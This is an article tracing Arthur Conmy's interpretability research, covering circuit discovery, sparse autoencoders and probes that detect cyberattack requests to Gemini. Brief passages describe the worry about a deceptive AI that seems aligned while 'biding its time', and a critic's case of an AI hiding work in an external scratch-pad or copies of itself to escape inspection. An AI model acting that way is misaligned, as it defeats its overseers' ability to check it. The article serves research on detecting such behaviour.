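# Arthur Conmy on whether interpretability is useful for AI safety

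## 2022 to 2023: finding circuits and automating the search

Arthur Conmy is a research engineer who works on AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He co-wrote two of the papers that founded the study of circuits in language models, then worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and now works at Anthropic, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. More than once he has co-written a paper showing that something simpler worked better than one of his own tools, which makes his views on what interpretability is good for worth following.

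### Basic terms and the original hope

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are its activations. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining what a network does in terms of its internal parts, which is roughly how Conmy defined it for a lecture at the University of Cambridge (2026). A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour.

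Training a linear probe is a way to use activations that takes fewer resources. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmful intent, directly from the activations. It can show that the information is present, but not how the model arrived at it. Researchers need to compare any technique they propose with a baseline, the simplest competing method, such as changing the prompt.

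The safety case for the harder route rested largely on concern about deceptive AI. In a 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, later Conmy's colleague at Google DeepMind, described the worry that developers might build a very capable system that seems aligned and be unable to tell whether it is "just biding its time". Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of alignment, since a deceptive system would behave well too. If people understood the model part by part, they could look for the deception directly. In a LessWrong discussion with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, a commenter said that developers who found deception might keep the model back, stop building systems that way, or train against the deception.

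### A circuit for one grammatical task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt at such an explanation in a language model, though it covered only a very small piece of behaviour. It studied how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes a sentence in which one of two named people hands something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Conmy was one of the paper's five authors, all at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

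GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The team traced the behaviour to 26 of these heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In the main part of the circuit, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the name movers, then copies the remaining name to the output.

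To test the account, the team switched off every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The full model favoured the right name by 3.56 logits (raw scores, before conversion to probabilities), and the circuit alone kept 87% of that margin. In a stricter test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still matched. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for mismatches found some sets of heads that opened a gap of 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original margin. A simpler baseline circuit, without the backup and negative heads described below, also came close to the full model's performance on the first test, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that the explanation is complete.

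One reason for the trouble was redundancy. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, because heads that had been doing something else took over their function. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. Conmy later looked at another model, GPT-Neo, and wrote on the Alignment Forum that such compensation seemed to him to occur without dropout too, though less.

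The team also tried using the circuit to predict which sentences would confuse the model. Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should mislead it. As predicted, adding something like "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control sentences that repeated only the subject. But the team conceded that, with enough effort, people could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

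Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### ACDC: pruning the network one connection at a time

Finding those heads by hand was slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) broke the work into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and run experiments to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), performs only the last step, and a person still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

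ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately). Each edge carries one node's output into another. At the level of detail the team mostly used, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

To test an edge, the researcher needs a normal prompt and a corrupted one, which is similar but shouldn't trigger the behaviour. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt has three different names. ACDC runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces one edge's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, then recomputes everything downstream. If that edge mattered, the model's predictions change.

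ACDC measures the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), summed over possible next tokens. It is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they separate. Write G for the full model, H for the graph as pruned so far, and H′ for H with one more edge replaced. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. The search begins at the output and works back towards the input, trying every incoming edge of each node, usually those from later layers first. Removed edges keep their corrupted values in all later tests.

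Suppose a toy network has two heads, A and B, with five connections, and τ = 0.05 (these numbers are invented).

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence with edge replaced | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | keep |
| A → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.29 | keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | remove |
| input → A | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.39 | keep |

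The remaining circuit is input → A → B → output. Its total divergence is 0.06, which is above the threshold τ because τ limits only the increase from each removal.

The order in which ACDC tests connections can also change which ones it keeps. Suppose that A and B each carried the same information to the output and that either was enough. ACDC would remove whichever connection it tried first, with no effect on the output, and then keep the other, which would now be necessary. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny network with this structure, an "OR gate", and ACDC found only one of its two inputs. This can matter in real models too, since GPT-2 Small has backup heads for real tasks.

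### How well ACDC recovered known circuits

The team judged ACDC mainly by whether it rediscovered circuits that people had already found. In the "Greater-Than" task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit people had found, and recovered all five types of component. On the indirect-object task, ACDC ran for eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 already identified.

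Those are single runs at chosen thresholds. To measure agreement with the human circuit across many thresholds, the team used the area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. The other two methods in the table are Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to mask by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks components by a gradient-based score. All three methods used corrupted activations here.

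| Task, scored on edges | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head Importance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Completing Python docstrings | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |

These results depend heavily on the metric. When the team replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric, ACDC's score fell to 0.589 on the indirect-object task and 0.461 on Greater-Than. The 68-edge result came from a run with that same Greater-Than metric, at one threshold. So ACDC could find a good circuit, but a researcher who didn't already have the circuit humans had found would have had trouble knowing which setting to trust.

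ACDC also tended to miss heads that push against the right answer. On the indirect-object task, it found these "negative" heads only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that the original study had not documented. Conmy and colleagues also warned that the human-found circuits were unreliable as ground truth, because the researchers who found them had probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. Some early evidence suggested that ACDC could do more than rediscover known circuits. Another group used it to trace how GPT-2 Small chooses "he" or "she", then checked the path in normal runs of the model.

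ACDC remains a standard example of automated circuit search, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still uses it to explain the method. Rediscovering known circuits is now a weaker test, at least for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent may already know the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in detail and credits it to Anthropic.

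### A cheaper approximation beats it

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Within months, Conmy had co-written a paper on a way to avoid this, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023). According to the paper, Aaquib Syed and Can Rager proposed combining ACDC with attribution patching, an existing technique. Conmy advised them to score edges instead of nodes.

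Attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement without performing it. Let L be the metric, and let e be the activation on an edge, with one value on the normal prompt and another on the corrupted prompt. Then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e

The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the metric at the starting point. One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) gives the slopes for every edge at once. The researcher ranks edges by the size of the estimate and keeps the top ones. KL divergence can't be the metric because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every slope is zero.

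Syed and colleagues write that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That looks like an overstatement, because the algorithm tests each edge once and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Conmy gave a podcast interview that summer, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanizing Mechanistic Interpretability with Arthur Conmy* (2023), and its notes include a correction on the same subject, that he had meant to say "quadratic in nodes". Even so, running three passes instead of tens of thousands takes far less computation.

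On two of three tasks, the approximation did better at recovering the circuits humans had found, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. But when the team checked the estimates against real replacements on the docstring task, the two agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. The approximation follows a straight line, so it goes wrong where the true curve bends. To use invented numbers, if an activation moves by 2 along a slope of 0.1, the estimated change in the metric is 0.2, but the real change may be only 0.1 if the curve flattens along the way.

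The authors called it surprising that attribution patching, a poor estimate of what ACDC measures, found circuits better than ACDC did. This may partly be because attribution patching can rank edges usefully even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. It may also be because the methods were scored against imperfect circuits found by humans, so a higher score need not mean a more accurate account of the model. The authors recommended using attribution patching first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest. In the docstring test, this combination beat attribution patching alone.

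Later researchers kept the idea and tried to reduce its error. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

### One attention head, explained to 76.9%

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the negative heads that ACDC tended to miss. Conmy shared the main credit with Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing. They wanted to explain how head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small behaves on ordinary web text, not just on one artificial task.

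They concluded that the head stops the model from copying too readily. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This also explains why the head had seemed to work against the right answer in the indirect-object task, where the word the model was about to copy happened to be correct.

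To measure how much of the head this covers, the team deleted everything it does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from removing its direct effect entirely:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's effect removed)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model. The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

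McDougall and colleagues believed this was the most comprehensive account yet of any component in a language model, but they could not say exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly, and they did not know why models form such heads. In one setting, copy suppression accounted for 39% of self-repair (the compensation that had complicated the 2022 study), and backup heads there worked by a different mechanism. The account also covered only one of 144 heads, in a model that was tiny by 2023 standards. Conmy later turned to sparse autoencoders, a method of searching for concepts in activations instead of explaining heads one by one, and he and his colleagues eventually stopped treating complete explanations as the goal.

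### What he said about safety

The July 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution ended with a chapter on the "Path to AI safety". Conmy's written statements on the subject from this period are modest, and most are joint. In their impact statement, Conmy and colleagues hoped that better interpretability would let people predict new model properties, control behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and correct errors. They acknowledged that its biggest effect might be more capable AI or easier misuse, but judged the benefits of transparency larger. They wrote that ACDC "isn't mature enough" for uses where society depends on knowing a model's exact behaviour. McDougall and colleagues wanted explanations that hold across a wide range of text, because an explanation that fits only a narrow dataset can mislead, and knowing the mechanism can make it possible to predict what a model will do on inputs unlike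 its training data.

Conmy's personal comments from this period are brief. While at Redwood, where he worked in 2022 and 2023, he replied on the Alignment Forum to a critic who had raised the case of an AI that draws on resources outside the model. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the examples of a network that keeps its memory in an external scratch-pad or starts a copy of itself to do part of the work. Someone who inspected only the network would miss part of such a system. Conmy asked for a fuller version of the critique and said he did not find it obvious that interpretability "can't or won't work in such settings". He left open the possibility that it would work without predicting that it would. David Krueger answered that interpretability could work if it was used to prevent the situation before it was too late, but otherwise probably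 would not.

In another early comment, Conmy, again writing for himself, said that comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions was likely to be "very valuable". One of his reasons was that some people expect much of the risk to come from fine-tuning.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, raised a more basic objection. Its author argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially when countering deception, and suspected that Redwood had stopped its interpretability work for this reason. The papers Conmy co-wrote in these two years mostly compared interpretability methods with one another or with circuits found by hand, so they could not settle whether other approaches work better. The closest they came to a practical test was the set of confusing sentences from 2022, but Conmy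 and his co-authors had already granted that nobody needed the circuit to write those sentences.

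## 2024 to March 2025: building sparse autoencoders, then testing them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few components. Researchers hope that each component is a concept a person would recognise. During 2024 Conmy, by then at Google DeepMind, helped make SAEs more accurate. He also helped test whether they were useful, with mostly disappointing results.

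### How a sparse autoencoder works

People can't simply read concepts off the individual numbers in an activation, because many of those numbers respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers. A model can fit many more directions than it has numbers if it uses only a few directions on any one piece of text.

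An autoencoder searches for those directions. Let x be an activation. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of strengths, f, with one entry for each latent (a direction that the autoencoder learns):

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training then minimises

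loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once, and none would need to mean anything. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, they look at the text that activates a latent and guess what it represents.

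The most ambitious hope for sparse autoencoders was that they would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later wrote that many people had seen autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on such a list.

### Why the best guess for 2 was 1.5

The sparsity penalty has a side effect, which Conmy had at first missed. He had thought it was exactly the right penalty for the job, and changed his mind after reading a claim that autoencoders undershoot. In a forum comment to another researcher, Lee Sharkey, Conmy gave a toy example. An autoencoder with a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error of its guess plus the size of the guess. For a positive guess x,

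loss = (x − 2)² + x

The slope of this is 2(x − 2) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. So training pushes the network towards 1.5, even though it could produce 2.

More generally, if the true value is t, the best guess is t − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. The penalty is meant to set weak latents to zero, but it also makes every strong latent too small, an error known as shrinkage.

Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan jointly led the work on one fix, published with colleagues as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The encoder detects which latents are present and estimates how strong they are, but only the detection needs a penalty. The paper therefore splits the encoder into two parts that share most of their weights. One part is a gate that switches latents on or off, and the penalty applies only to this part. The other part estimates the strengths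 and can give the full value of 2.

A few months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with Conmy again a co-author, found a simpler design. Their JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold. Anything below the threshold becomes zero, and anything above it passes through unchanged. The penalty is now on the number of active latents, whatever their size. In Conmy's example, with λ = 1, the two penalties compare like this:

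| Guess | Squared error | Loss with a penalty on size | Loss with a penalty on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A count doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, so training has no slope to follow. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly, and the team estimated its slope from the activations close to the threshold.

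Both designs reconstructed activations better than older ones. On models of up to seven billion parameters, the gated version needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. But people did not find the new latents clearly easier to interpret in either study.

### Gemma Scope

Training autoencoders on every part of a large model costs more than most academic groups can afford. In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released a ready-made set for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Conmy was one of the ten authors. The set covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It had more than 400 autoencoders in the main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. The work took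 over a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Lieberum and colleagues hoped the approach might eventually help fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. They also called it immature, and noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure an autoencoder's quality.

### First practical tests

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, they tried to use them to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They started with a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, so that lucky guesses didn't count as knowledge. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

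The researchers looked for latents that were often active on text about hazardous biology but rarely on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Whenever one became active, they set its strength to a fixed negative number, because setting it to zero did nothing. In one case study, pushing a single latent about evolution and natural selection to around −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one with over 99% probability. This happened for 19 of the 24 orderings, with almost no damage elsewhere.

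Removing more of the knowledge took ten or more latents, and with that many the method lost its advantage. An existing technique that fine-tunes the model's weights removed a similar amount and did less harm to answers on unrelated subjects, although the autoencoder did less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. The team also replaced the chosen directions with random ones. This made unlearning much worse on one model, as expected if the directions carry the knowledge, but made no difference on the other, which suggests that the intervention there was mostly just disrupting the model. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the way of intervening with them would have to change a lot.

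Their test became one of eight measures in a larger benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Conmy, one of fifteen authors, worked on the unlearning measure. The main finding was a problem for the previous year's work, because better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on other tasks. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but kept separate concepts apart much better. On several tasks, simpler baselines beat all the autoencoders.

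The benchmark also measured a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both for a sentence about pigs. It can activate only one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". Similarly, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, with no warning to anyone using it as a detector.

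### The harmful-intent experiment

The DeepMind team then chose a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful user requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in an informal post. Conmy was the third of its eight authors.

They compared two kinds of linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A dense probe uses all the numbers in an activation, here from layer 20. A sparse probe uses only one or a few of an autoencoder's latents. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets. Both sets included disguised prompts, but the disguises were different.

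The team expected the dense probe to do better on data like the training data, and the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar data. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, and the autoencoder has found those concepts, a probe limited to them should not rely on accidental patterns that a dense probe might pick up.

The opposite happened. The score in the table is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

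| Probe | On the training data | On out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit the data | Worse than dense, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than dense |
| Dense, but on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.001 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

The reconstruction probe could use every latent at once, so its lower score can't come from having too few latents. The autoencoder had lost some information about harmful intent, and this barely affected the probe's score until the data changed.

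Gemma Scope's autoencoders may have done worse than the dense probe because they had not been trained on the model's side of conversations. The team fine-tuned them on real chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the datasets. The team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by spotting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so the dense probe got its excellent score on data that the autoencoder had helped to clean. The team thought they could probably have found the flaws in other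 ways, given more time.

Smith and colleagues didn't know why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. They concluded that autoencoders were "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and made fundamental research on them a lower priority "for the moment". The team kept autoencoders as a tool, expecting them to stay useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

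Conmy is credited on three of the post's five research parts: training autoencoders on chat data, the probing experiment and the debugging of the datasets. The wider conclusions belong to all eight authors, though Nanda wrote afterwards that the team disagreed about how much the probing result should count.

### The same answer on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from grammar to whether a headline had made the front page. This breadth matters because a single task could have been an unlucky choice. Conmy was not an author, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan were, so the two projects are not fully independent.

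They asked what a practitioner would gain from having autoencoders available. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added autoencoder probes to the options and picked again. With plenty of clean data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets the second time, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets with out-of-distribution tests, autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

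In one of these failures, a latent that seemed to mean "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It detected the English phrase, but anyone who trusted its label would have expected it to work in both languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can make autoencoders look more successful than they are. Ordinary probes usually use only the last token of a text. When autoencoder probes could use every token, they beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets tested, up from 2.2%. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too. Autoencoders did better on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single latent considerably outperformed the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. However, the ordinary probe could also reveal that the labels were bad.

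The DeepMind team later blamed some of the lost time on its choice of measurements. Looking back on 2024, it admitted serious tactical errors and said it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could explain any activation in understandable terms. It had learned far more from tests on practical tasks than from improving reconstruction. This criticism of its research strategy covers the period when Conmy helped design the gated and JumpReLU versions.

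### Autoencoders, or interpretability as a whole?

In an exchange on X, which he copied under the March post, Marks argued that the team had drawn too narrow a lesson. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers work better when they use only a few understandable concepts. In his view, when a simple method works as well, people should conclude that interpretability is needed less often than they had believed. He counted linear probes as such a method if the user only wants a classifier and never examines what it has learned.

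In one of his examples, from his own work, autoencoders helped researchers discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model as a challenge. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of the team's reasons for changing course. He said that several other practical tests had failed, that autoencoders had many known faults, and that their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

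Conmy agreed with most of what Marks had said, and his reply was more sweeping than the post he had just co-written. "I personally have more broadly updated down on interp," he wrote. Since the project's first experiments, he had done little mechanistic interpretability and had worked on model internals and evaluations instead. He also thought autoencoders were "underperforming relative to investment from the field". He called new work Anthropic published that day exciting, but saw "a lot of ifs" before autoencoders added real value to safety that other methods could not.

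Marks still saw a role for interpretability where nobody has the data to train a good probe. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies might learn to rely on gender. A developer could retrain it using labelled examples that separate gender from profession, but if there were none, someone might still recognise the latents that respond to gender and switch them off. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words had worked well in his own test of this idea, which made the task a weaker demonstration. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise often in practice, since anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put it into collecting data instead.

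A commenter also objected that the experiment favoured probes, because the team began with a human definition of harmful intent and then looked for it in the model. A supervised probe is built for that task, whereas an autoencoder might find the model's own, slightly different concept. Predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse, might have been a fairer test. This objection is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that autoencoders find nothing real. It is less relevant to someone who needs to detect harmful requests, because their detector has to match the human definition.

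In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso called giving up on sparse autoencoders "an overcorrection", though he admitted that they had not helped in his own research. He saw them as the best attempt so far to find the concepts a model uses, and thought models could not be fully understood without finding those concepts. The autoencoders' errors need not ruin an analysis, because researchers who trace circuits through latents can add the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as a separate node. If that node turns out to matter, they know the explanation is incomplete. His case is strongest for people who want a full understanding. Smith and colleagues doubted that a single true set of concepts exists, and would accept a rough account if it helped with a practical problem.

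Conmy still built some autoencoders after March. He co-wrote Gemma Scope 2, a set that Google released later in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the set as covering the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set also includes transcoders, which imitate what a block of the network does to its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. This work fits the March conclusion that autoencoders were worth keeping as a tool.

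Other researchers have continued to work on unlearning, the first practical task that Conmy and his co-authors tried. The title of *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a more optimistic claim than Farrell and colleagues did. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) use newer methods for the same goal.

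## February 2025 to early 2026: simple methods on real safety tasks

On 24 February 2025, a month before the DeepMind team published its negative results on autoencoders, Conmy and Neel Nanda advertised jobs on Google DeepMind's new applied interpretability team, which Conmy would run. Their recruitment post also contains the fullest argument that Conmy has put his name to about how interpretability can be useful. The team would use models' internals to improve the safety of production models, the ones the public uses. It would start with Conmy and one new hire, who would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods.

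### The argument for working on production models

Researchers keep inventing ways to look inside models, but companies use extremely few of them in their products, so it is hard to know which ones help. Conmy and Nanda wanted to try methods on real problems because this gives researchers feedback they can use to build better tools. They also thought they could pass on what they learned, since they had close links to other interpretability researchers through MATS.

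The feedback is only informative if a method can fail, so the post set a rule about baselines. If a technique that used activations could not beat something as simple as changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation), the team should work on a different problem and tell people about the limitation. The rule applies to one problem at a time, so a method that loses on one task may still be worth trying on another.

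Conmy had defended a similar standard on his own. In a forum comment about a paper whose results seemed to fail a check against random data, he wrote that the point of mechanistic interpretability was not to be "another interpretability field dominated by pretty pictures" that fail basic sanity checks.

The post also argued for deploying methods early, even on less serious problems. Conmy had recently worked with the Gemini Safety team on protections that used model internals to deal with violations of existing safety policies. This required making activations available inside the highly optimised code that runs Gemini, and later projects could reuse that work. The post called the project highly impactful because of the precedent it set. This is the authors' judgement of a project Conmy worked on, but the point about infrastructure is good. Companies might ignore a technique because it doesn't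 help or because it takes too much work to try, and the second explanation becomes less likely once the infrastructure exists.

One objection to counting probes as interpretability is that they don't translate a model's concepts into terms people understand, as most definitions require. Conmy and Nanda more or less accepted this, but they did not want to limit themselves to one definition and were happy to use any technique that drew on a model's weights or activations. They had the most experience with such techniques and thought other people neglected them.

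They added that a fair comparison has to account for the baseline's drawbacks. Fine-tuning the model itself to act as a classifier would change how the model behaves, whereas using a probe does not. A probe could be the better choice even if it was less accurate.

A weakness of the argument is that using methods in production gives feedback only on problems that today's products have. It can show whether a probe catches hackers, but not whether any method would catch a future model hiding its goals. The post offered only the hope that practical work would bring researchers closer to more ambitious kinds of interpretability.

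### How a probe scores a prompt

One of the projects the post proposed was to help build probes that detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. Such a probe uses activations that the model has already computed while reading the prompt. At a layer near the middle of the network, each token j has an activation xⱼ. A linear probe multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the token a score, w · xⱼ. It then averages the scores of all n tokens, adds a learned constant b, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

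p = σ((1/n) Σ w · xⱼ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p is above a chosen threshold, the developer's system can step in instead of letting the model answer as usual.

Pooling combines the token scores into one number, and averaging is a poor pooling method when prompts are long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every harmful token scores 6, every harmless one scores −2, and b is zero. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind has an average of 2, so p = 0.88. If the same 50 harmful tokens are among 99,950 harmless ones, the average falls to almost −2 and p drops to 0.12.

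The probe could use the highest token score instead of the average, but then long prompts cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. A second language model used as a monitor has to process the whole prompt again, at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The table compares the options for a monitor with 10 billion parameters and activations of 4,000 numbers. These sizes are also invented, but the small network in the second row has the same shape as the one in the Gemini probes.

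| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the language model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | 20 billion | 1 |
| Probe with a small network (two layers of width 100) | About 820,000 | About 1/24,000 |
| Linear probe | 8,000 | 1/2,500,000 |

### Probes for Gemini

In January 2026, the project led to a paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), on detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Conmy proposed the project, ran almost all the final evaluations of the probes, wrote the final paper and shared the main credit with János Kramár.

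The team trained its probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and made every test set differ in some way from the training data. Some test prompts contained over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code with a request placed before, after or inside it. The team could train a probe directly on long prompts, but the prompts' activations did not fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The team therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

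The design it selected computes a weighted average of the token scores in every window of ten neighbouring tokens, with learned weights, and uses the highest average. Harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute this score, and a single odd token affects it less than it would if the probe used the highest token score.

The last column of the table gives a weighted average of each method's error rates, which the team used to compare the methods. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight, 50, because almost all users are harmless. Missed attacks had a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions had a weight of 2. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned into stories.

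| Classifier | False alarms on long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Missed rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole prompt) | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
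| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

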